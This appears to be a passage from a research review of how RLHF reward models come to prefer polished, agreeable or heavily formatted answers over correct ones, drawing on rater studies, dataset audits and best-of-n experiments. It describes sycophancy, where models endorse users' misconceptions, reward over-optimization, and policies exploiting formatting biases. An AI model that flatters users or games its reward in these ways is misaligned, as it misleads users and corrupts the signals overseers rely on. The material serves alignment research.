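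The usual accuracy test may barely show this. If the wrong answer is more polished than the correct one in only 5% of the test pairs, the reward model can get all of those pairs wrong and still score 95%.

Those conflicting pairs would eventually correct the weights if the reward model could measure correctness perfectly. But suppose its internal check for correctness is right only 80% of the time, while the more polished answer is correct 95% of the time, and the two signals err independently. The best fit gives the more polished answer log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 points, and the answer that passes the check log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39 points. The more polished answer therefore scores higher whenever the two signals disagree. More pairs in the same proportions would not change these weights, but the check would get the larger weight if the more polished answer were wrong in more than 20% of the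 pairs.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes a similar problem for DPO. It separates core features, which determine the preference, from spurious ones, which don't. A model can come to rely on a spurious feature because chosen answers have more of it, or because it varies with a core feature and takes on some of that feature's weight. Both causes depend on the training distribution, so collecting more data from the same distribution doesn't remove them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the same diagnosis of a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset in which surface cues predict the chosen answer.

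Core and spurious features are harder to separate in real answers than in theory. Extra length can be padding or a necessary explanation, so some weight on length may be justified. How often core and spurious features conflict in real datasets also has to be measured.

One way to measure a shortcut is to use Moya and colleagues' "ties", which are pairs of answers with the same core features but different styles. Any difference in score between the two answers must come from style. If raters consider them equally good but the reward model scores the more polished one much higher, the model is relying too heavily on style. The case for a shortcut is stronger if the same raters prefer a correct answer to a more polished wrong one.

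### Comparisons missing from the data

If polish and correctness always occur together in the training pairs, the data determine only the sum of their weights, as in the earlier example with length. If that sum is 2, weights of 1.5 for polish and 0.5 for correctness fit the labels exactly as well as 0.5 and 1.5. But when a polished, wrong answer is compared with a plain, correct one, the first set of weights predicts that 73% of raters will choose the wrong answer, and the second predicts 27%. The preference data can't show which set is right, so the ranking depends on other things, such as what the network learned in pretraining.

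Proofs that comparisons reveal the true reward assume that no comparisons are missing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for instance, defines identifiability using an infinite dataset in which every possible pair appears infinitely often. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. A reward model trained on it may learn about formatting or when to refuse, but nothing about subtle errors. Bai and colleagues similarly explained the misleading election answer by saying that their training data contained nothing like it.

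The Bradley-Terry model puts all the answers to a prompt on one scale, so it can rank two answers that raters never compared by using their comparisons of each with a third. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a polished, correct answer to a plain, correct one, and 70% prefer that polished answer to a polished, wrong one. Subtracting the log-odds puts the polished, wrong answer 1.35 points above the plain, correct one and predicts that 79% of raters would choose the wrong answer. Raters who saw those two answers side by side might well care more about the error than this calculation assumes.

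Repeated rounds of training can widen the gap. As Casper and colleagues explain, features that the reward model overrates become more common in new comparisons, and features it underrates disappear. If it underrates plain answers, the policy will write fewer of them, and raters will get fewer chances to correct the score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) illustrates the danger in simulated tasks where the researchers knew the true reward. Compared with a reward learned from correct labels, one learned from labels with errors was closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the behavior that reinforcement learning produced.

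A modest number of correctly labeled comparisons of the missing kind could be enough to close a coverage gap. To check for such a gap, a researcher could train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. If the models agree on ordinary pairs but disagree when a polished, wrong answer is paired with a plain, correct one, the data probably don't determine which answer ranks higher. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because reward models built from the same language model could share a bias toward polish.

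### A scorer without the facts

Sometimes a reward model's input lacks the information needed to determine which answer is right. For example, a rater who compares two summaries of a contract may have the contract open. If the developer leaves the contract out of the reward model's input, the model can score the summaries only on how plausible they sound.

Suppose a reward model can detect only a difference in level of detail between the summaries in each of 1,000 pairs, and the more detailed summary is the accurate one in 700 of them. Even with perfect labels, the best it can do is score the more detailed summary higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in every pair. It then ranks the inaccurate summary first in the other 300. Better raters and more pairs of the same kind can't change this, because the reward model can't detect what distinguishes the 300 pairs from the 700.

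*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models struggle with the symbolic work needed to check mathematical answers, so they rely on how detailed the solution is. It concludes that these models suit only qualities that are visible on the surface and important everywhere, such as politeness. That seems too strong, because reward models start from language models that already encode many facts, and converting 500 seconds into minutes takes little calculation. As language models improve, this weakness should matter less for common knowledge, but even a larger network can't check an answer against a contract that is missing from its input.

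If missing knowledge is the main cause, supplying the contract, or a note that sunlight takes eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach Earth, should reverse the ranking. If the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher, something else is outweighing the facts. The causes can also combine. In the shortcut calculation, a check that was right only half the time would add log(0.5/0.5), or zero, so polish alone would decide the ranking.

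### Selecting the highest score

A rare error from any of these causes can become common when developers select the highest-scoring answer. If a share p of the policy's samples are wrong answers that the reward model scores above all other answers, best-of-n returns one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, this gives the 81% from the earlier best-of-16 example. With p at 1%, best-of-16 returns one about 15% of the time, and best-of-64 about 47%.

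That calculation assumes the worst case, in which those wrong answers outscore every correct one. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case. Best-of-n changes the share of wrong answers by

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where g is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. For best-of-16, the exponent is 15. An answer in the middle of the score range gets a value of 0.5^15, or about 0.00003, while one at the 99th percentile gets about 0.86. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how common wrong answers are near the top.

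Suppose wrong answers make up 10% of all samples and 30% of the top-scoring tenth. Best-of-16 returns a wrong answer about 26% of the time. If wrong answers make up only 2% of the top tenth, selection lowers the error rate from 10% to about 4%. A reward model with some bad rankings can therefore reduce errors overall if correct answers usually fill the top places.

The policy also has to generate a wrong answer before best-of-n can select it. If a wrong answer that the reward model ranks highest appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-16 returns it only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such answers more common, because each update raises the probability of high-scoring answers in the next batch.

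Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's average error matters less than its error on the answers that optimization finds. The result is over-optimization, in which the true objective improves and then declines as the proxy rises. The Interconnects account of Schulman's talk distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting to the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judgment.

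## What human raters reward when they compare answers

In the earlier calculation, raters who miss a mistake pick the polished answer 80% of the time, so they choose the wrong answer more than half the time overall if they catch fewer than 37.5% of mistakes. Experiments suggest that crowdworkers can fall below that level, especially when a wrong answer sounds confident.

### Confident answers and missed errors

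In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group marked each answer for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, and false statements much less. The second group may have cared little about false statements, or the two groups may not have found them reliably.

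Workers also struggled to judge facts separately from overall quality. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these answers as false more often than answers written for the prompt.

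A second experiment varied the style of the answers through instructions that the workers couldn't see. The researchers used four separate instructions, telling the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, as an expert would, to be cautious and uncertain, to use very simple language, or to use very complex language. Because these instructions could change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. They left refusals out of the results, since the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

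| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found false statements in | Researchers found false statements in |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported false statements about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often in cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would explain their fewer errors. Complex language had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported false statements. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers and could easily be chance. The difference between cautious and assertive answers is larger.

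These results give a rough value for d, the chance that a rater spots a mistake. Four workers checked each answer, and the researchers took the majority view, counting ties as half. If the workers judged independently and raised no false alarms, each would have needed to spot about 30% of the errors in ordinary answers, 18% in assertive ones and 55% in cautious ones to produce the rates in the table. The first two values are below the 37.5% threshold, which assumes a strong preference for polish that the experiment did not measure directly. However, quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), and cautious answers received the lowest ratings. The correlation doesn't show whether an assertive tone raised the ratings or good answers seemed more assertive.

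### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined this in human preference data and in the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The results predate Anthropic's current models, but the study is unusual in testing people and a reward model on the same questions.

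The researchers used 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers scored each feature 1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did and 0 if they were equal. They fitted a weight for each feature by logistic regression, as in the simplified reward model described earlier.

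When two replies differed in only one feature, that feature moved the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one of them by up to about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although assertiveness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favored truthful replies, but truthfulness and agreement conflict when the user is wrong.

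Suppose truthfulness, agreement and assertiveness each shift the preference from 50% to 56%, a weight of 0.24. A false reply that agrees with the user and sounds more assertive would then beat a truthful one 56% of the time, because it has two of the three features and the truthful reply has only one. In the actual data, truthfulness may have mattered more than the regression suggests, because GPT-4 judged it without an answer key and random errors in those judgments would shrink its estimated weight.

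For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers compared three replies: a bare disagreement, such as "I don't think that's right"; a paragraph explaining the mistake; and a persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception. They used an older reward model to choose the persuasive paragraph from 4,096 attempts.

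For 95% of the misconceptions tested, the Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive false reply above a truthful one that disagreed without explaining why. When the truthful reply included an explanation, it usually scored higher. But on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

The 95% result is hard to interpret because the truthful reply gave no explanation, so the reward model may have scored it low for lacking content. The comparison with the explained correction is fairer, though only the false replies were selected from thousands of attempts. The hardest group contained 33 misconceptions, so 45% is about 15 of them. Some are debatable, such as the claim that learning music improves thinking, and the researchers warn that a few of their misconceptions may be true.

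For each misconception, five crowdworkers then chose between the explained correction and the persuasive false reply. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were asked only which reply was better and were told not to check facts elsewhere. The misconception was attributed to someone else, so they had no personal belief to defend. This tests how well people without expertise or sources can resist a good argument for something false, which is a harder task than many raters face.

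Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model they had told to deceive the user. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply supported the falsehood about 75% of the time. Choosing a truthful reply whenever one was available would have reduced that figure to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a reply that supported the falsehood even though a truthful one was available.

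Optimizing for the reward sometimes reduced sycophancy. In a separate best-of-n test, the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. As they drew more, the selected answers less often adopted a user's wrong guess or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 more often repeated the mistakes about poems and adjusted its feedback on arguments to suit the user's opinion. Some sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

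The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a request for truthful answers. The request contained no facts about the questions, so the result suggests that the reward model could often identify the better answer but gave truth too little weight by default.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta revisited the human data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026). They point out that users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and to score how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit approval. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes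 from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries.

Some of this preference for agreement was justified. When the user's factual claim was valid, raters favored agreement by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena. They also favored it on contested factual claims, by 9.8 and 7.8 points. The datasets differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where Arena voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, HH-RLHF raters favored it by 3.4, and Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They think the differences are partly due to how each project asked for judgments. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and raters, so this comparison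 can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

People may choose an agreeable assistant without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing an assistant to talk to is different from grading a factual answer. But if some raters knowingly choose a wrong answer because they find it more pleasant, wrong answers will win more often than the calculation at the start predicts, since it assumed that raters who spot a mistake always choose the correct answer.

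### How stable the labels are

A label is also less useful if the same person would have given a different one on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often mistakes passing reactions for genuine preferences. In the PRISM human feedback dataset, they found 683 cases in which a person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

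Ghafouri and colleagues got their main result from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. To find inconsistent raters, the researchers compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Counting only the consistent raters changed the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

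The measure of inconsistency can make a careful rater look less consistent than one who scores every prompt on a theme alike, because those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. The simulation behind the flipped verdicts also used panels of only five raters. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the consistent half, but it changed for 11 even when they came from the inconsistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

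Harm ratings are only indirect evidence about factual labels. People can reasonably disagree about how harmful a request is, but a factual question, such as how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, has one correct answer. PluriHarms raters also scored single prompts rather than comparing two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues think labels probably reflect stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Consistent bias matters more for a reward model than random inconsistency, so the more relevant finding is that the inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. A similar tendency to be lenient about errors would matter for factual labels, but the study did not test for one.

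*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged stress may bias raters in the same direction, toward answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. For illustration, if a fifth of labels came from stressed raters, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer would rise by three percentage points. The paper does not measure raters, and its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderators, who review disturbing material rather than compare chatbot answers.

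The paper also makes five predictions and plans a pilot study of three successive versions of an open language model. The pilot would test whether comforting language can be measured reliably in the models' answers, but not whether stressed raters caused it. Testing that would require either a controlled experiment or records of what individual raters had seen and how their choices changed, which companies generally keep private. The predictions concern emotional conversations, so even a positive result would provide little evidence about whether tired or distressed raters miss factual errors.

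### Raters who have time, expertise and sources

Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were hurried and had one-line instructions, may be a poor guide to the labels that train real systems if AI laboratories hire better-prepared raters to check facts. OpenAI's WebGPT project, for example, gave its contractors a 17-page manual and a trial task that staff checked by hand. Most of the contractors had degrees, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with quotations from sources in front of them.

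What raters should do also depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: applying the developer's own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about facts, and deciding on behalf of the public. A developer who wants evidence about facts should choose raters for their knowledge and ask them whether an answer is true. One who wants raters to decide for the public needs a representative group and has no reason to expect its members to agree. Raters asked a question like "Which answer do you prefer?" can't tell from it which role they have, so someone who chooses a pleasant answer despite a small error may be following the instructions correctly.

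Hosking and colleagues found that workers told to check answers for specific errors first gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely than did the ratings of workers who judged only overall quality. Although the error-checkers were also told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, they reported far fewer false statements than the researchers did. Lack of time may be part of the reason. Workers earned 60 pence for each pair they checked and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading the prompt and checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

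More expertise and better incentives do not guarantee accurate checking. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to propose research questions in fields where they had published, and AI systems wrote long reports in response. Each specialist then checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

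The researchers had planted errors in four out of five test claims. If the specialists judged every sound claim correctly, their score of 60.8% means they judged only about half of the false ones correctly. If they got every sound claim wrong, that share rises to 76%, the highest it could be. These claims were much harder than most chatbot questions, since checking one can take hours. The specialists were able to improve on their original score, reaching 90.9% accuracy over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI systems.

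Crowdworkers can do well on easier tasks. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, found that they often agreed with expert fact-checkers about individual statements, including ones on recent and sensitive topics. But those workers only had to decide whether a single statement was true. A rater comparing two long answers first has to notice which of many sentences needs checking. The Stack Overflow participants, who could search the web and run code, failed to recognize 39% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers.

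The objection is therefore strongest for errors that a rater can check quickly. A conscientious rater with a search engine should catch the sunlight mistake and prefer the short answer. With a long answer on a specialized subject, paying an expert for accuracy helps less unless the expert also has enough time and usable evidence. A laboratory's prompts, as well as its raters, determine which of these cases is more common in its training data.

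### Comparing raters with the reward model

Rater studies can't show how much of a bias ends up in the reward model. A reward model that copied raters' choices exactly would reproduce the wrong answer's 0.24-point lead from the earlier example. That lead could shrink or reverse if the model generalized from other pairs in which raters had caught similar errors, or grow if polished answers won most of the other pairs. Hosking and colleagues also note that reward models may add biases beyond those they found in annotators.

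Sharma and colleagues' regression used 23 features and correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in HH-RLHF, about the same as the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The reward model may have learned little beyond such features, or inconsistent labels may have limited the accuracy of both models. Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which, because two models can be right equally often while making different mistakes.

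Their misconception test is more direct, since people and the Claude 2 reward model judged the same kinds of reply, and both did worse on harder misconceptions. However, the reward model's training labels did not come from the people in the experiment, and some came from AI raters. To measure what training adds or removes, researchers would need to train a reward model on one group's choices, then have the group and the model judge new pairs in which the polished answer is wrong.

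## What the preference datasets contain

Much of the public research on reward models relies on a few open preference datasets. Outsiders can check these for labels that look wrong, styles that tend to win, and missing comparisons. Several groups have audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Most judged roughly a quarter of the labels doubtful, but one flagged 39%.

### Labels that look wrong

Liu, Yi and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2024) used GPT-4 to clean a version of HH-RLHF with 76,256 training pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair four times, picking the better answer without knowing which one the crowdworker had preferred. If at least three of the four judgments disagreed with the crowdworker's, the researchers reversed the label. They dropped pairs on which the judgments split evenly, pairs with an empty answer or two identical answers, and pairs in which the preferred answer was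 toxic. They reversed 27% of the labels and dropped 5% of the pairs.

GPT-4 disagreed with the labels more often when the answers came from better models. Among the helpfulness test pairs, it disagreed with 23% of the labels on answers from Anthropic's initial models and 42% of those on answers from later ones. The two answers in each later pair were probably closer in quality, which makes any label easier to dispute.

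The prompt told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally and didn't mention accuracy, so these reversals are not corrections of fact. Crowdworkers had judged the two qualities in separate tasks, so GPT-4 could overturn a reasonable label just by considering the other quality. The published prompt also lists the crowdworker's choice first. AI judges tend to favor the first answer, so GPT-4 may have disagreed less often than if the order had been shuffled.

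Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) got a similar figure by a different method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the pairs each time, and averaged the ten score gaps between the preferred and rejected answers. For about 25% of the pairs the average gap was negative, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many other gaps were close to zero. In one such pair, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine, and both replies only ask what kind the user has in mind.

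GPT-4 mostly agreed with the ten models. It chose the originally preferred answer in 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the most negative gaps.

Wang and colleagues tested how the doubtful labels affect training. They sorted the pairs by score gap, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on validation pairs that GPT-4 had cleaned. Models retrained on those two groups with the labels reversed were more accurate.

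However, a vote among reward models can also reverse good labels. If all ten models have learned to favor polished answers, they will score the wrong answer higher whenever a rater has correctly chosen a plain answer over a polished, wrong one. Reversing those labels would remove the pairs that could correct the shortcut, yet the retrained models would still look better on most of the remaining pairs.

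Evidence from DPO, which skips the separate reward model, has a similar limitation. Liu, Yi and colleagues trained two language models on the original and the cleaned data. Cleaning raised the average score of one model's answers from −10.1 to −9.4 and the other's from −9.3 to −9.0. But the scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model trained on AI feedback, which may simply favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce human labeling, reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's. DPO on the reversed labels also produced a larger improvement than DPO on the originals.

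*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by votes, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's count of HH-RLHF examples is exactly twice the number of pairs, so Cleanlab apparently checked each answer separately. Separate checks don't suit labels such as "rejected", which may only mean that the other answer was better. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer rate each answer on a scale, so some of the difference between datasets probably comes from the type of label.

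The effect of wrong labels depends on their pattern. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of labels at random in four datasets. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their original accuracy, and those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%. A model that was right on 70% of pairs and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right on only 55%, while guessing would be right on 50%. The models' predicted probabilities also moved toward one half, as theory predicts for random errors, but most rankings did not reverse.

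The label audits show that many labels are debatable, but not that the doubtful ones favor fluent wrong answers. They are therefore only weak evidence that polished mistakes mislead raters.

### Styles that win

A reward model can learn a shortcut even from correct labels if the preferred answers tend to share a style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

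Each feature was tested with 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to add the feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as the grammar, GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites, not the original, so both answers were likely to share any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset scored each pair, and three people chose between the same two answers. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, since these required expertise,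 and paid online participants to judge the rest.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60% of the time, but people preferred it only 34% of the time. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, which was also more often than people preferred it. They scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people preferred it, and the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

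Similar overall rates can hide disagreements about particular answers. The reward models and the human majority chose different answers in 41% of the sycophancy pairs, 13% of the structure pairs, and more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. The average across the five features was 39%. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes, since the three judges often disagreed with each other.

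The pairs were also not perfectly matched. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and a claim about the stress hormone cortisol. The researchers did not compare correct answers with wrong ones, so the results show which styles the models reward but not whether style outweighs an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Yet people chose the jargon version in only 21% of the rewritten pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon stands out more when little else differs. In ordinary answers, jargon may also come with expertise that people value, and a reward model that can't separate the two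 will partly reward the jargon itself.

Even a slight skew can decide a close comparison. If jargon were the only thing that mattered, a 54.4% win rate would correspond to a lead of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, under the Bradley-Terry model. An answer with jargon would then always score higher than an otherwise equal answer without it, so counting only which answer scores higher can make a weak preference look strong. The lead would put a wrong answer first only if the correct one was otherwise ahead by less than 0.18 points.

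For each of the five features, the researchers also measured how much more of it one answer in a rewritten pair had than the other, and correlated this difference with which answer was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

If one answer has the feature, the other lacks it, and each comes first equally often, the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs that the answer with the feature wins. A correlation of +0.36 then means that answer wins 68% of the time, and −0.12 means it wins 44%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because features such as length vary by degree. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, which is true of the size of the correlations. The opposite signs matter more, because they mean that the reward model,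 on average, favored features that people slightly disliked.

To weaken these shortcuts, the researchers created pairs that contradicted them. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the label unchanged. In each new pair, only the worse answer has the added feature, such as jargon. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, plus 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

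| Feature | How often the models chose it | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Disagreement increased for structure and sycophancy, though these increases could be due to chance. The models had not favored those two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

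The repair is good evidence that the models relied on jargon and vagueness as shortcuts. It also suggests a gap in the original data, since adding at most 1,000 pairs per feature changed the behavior of models trained on about 80,000 pairs. So few additions would probably have had less effect if the original data had contained many pairs in which a plainer answer beat one with more jargon.

### How little skew is enough

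In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced formatting preferences from a dataset to a reward model. They counted formatting features in a collection of 700,000 preference pairs that includes HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, then tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, made copies without it, and checked which version it scored higher.

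| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Model chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| List | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrase, such as "Sure" | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

The reward model leaned the same way as the data on all six features, even though five of the differences in the data are smaller than one percentage point. This doesn't prove that the skew caused the preferences, because answers with bold text may differ from other answers in many ways.

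In a controlled test, the researchers skewed a dataset themselves. They started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 had rated one answer clearly higher, then removed the pairs containing the formatting they wanted to study. A reward model trained on the remaining data scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time and the list version higher 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, always labeling the formatted one as better. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the rates rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. For lists, about 100 pairs were enough to reach 71.5%.

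The 500 pairs had such a large effect partly because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. They would probably matter less in a dataset where answers with lists often lose. But some features are rare in practice. Bold text, for example, appears in only about 2% of the answers in the larger collection, so relatively few pairs determine how a reward model scores it.

Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to select answers and in training. In a best-of-n test, Llama 3 wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected one. With the reward model that had learned both biases, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% when there was only one answer per prompt to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no added pairs, though typically by less.

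Repeated training had a larger effect. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with DPO in three rounds of 20,000 prompts. In each round, the current policy generated new answers, the biased reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained on the results. Bold text rose from 0.4% of answers to 26.9%, and lists from 27% to 55.6%. A single round with all 60,000 prompts raised bold text only to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%. With several rounds, later training can reinforce formatting learned in earlier rounds. PPO, which also keeps generating new answers during training, raised bold text to 22.7% and lists to 46.9%.

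The extra formatting did not clearly make the answers less accurate. After the three rounds, the policy's score on school math problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its scores on harder math and on coding changed by less than one point. After PPO, the school math score fell to 73.6%. Evidently, a policy can exploit a preference for formatting without giving many more wrong answers, at least on problems like these.

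### Target and spoiler features

Reward models can also learn preferences unrelated to formatting. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) divides a dataset's features into target features, which developers want the model to learn, and spoiler features, which it may learn by accident. For HH-RLHF, the target features are helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every conversation for these two features and for 17 spoiler features, including eloquence and positive tone.

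The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score, holding the prompt and the other features constant. They call this the feature imprint. The open-source project OpenAssistant had released one reward model trained without HH-RLHF and another trained on the same data plus HH-RLHF, so the researchers could see what the dataset changed.

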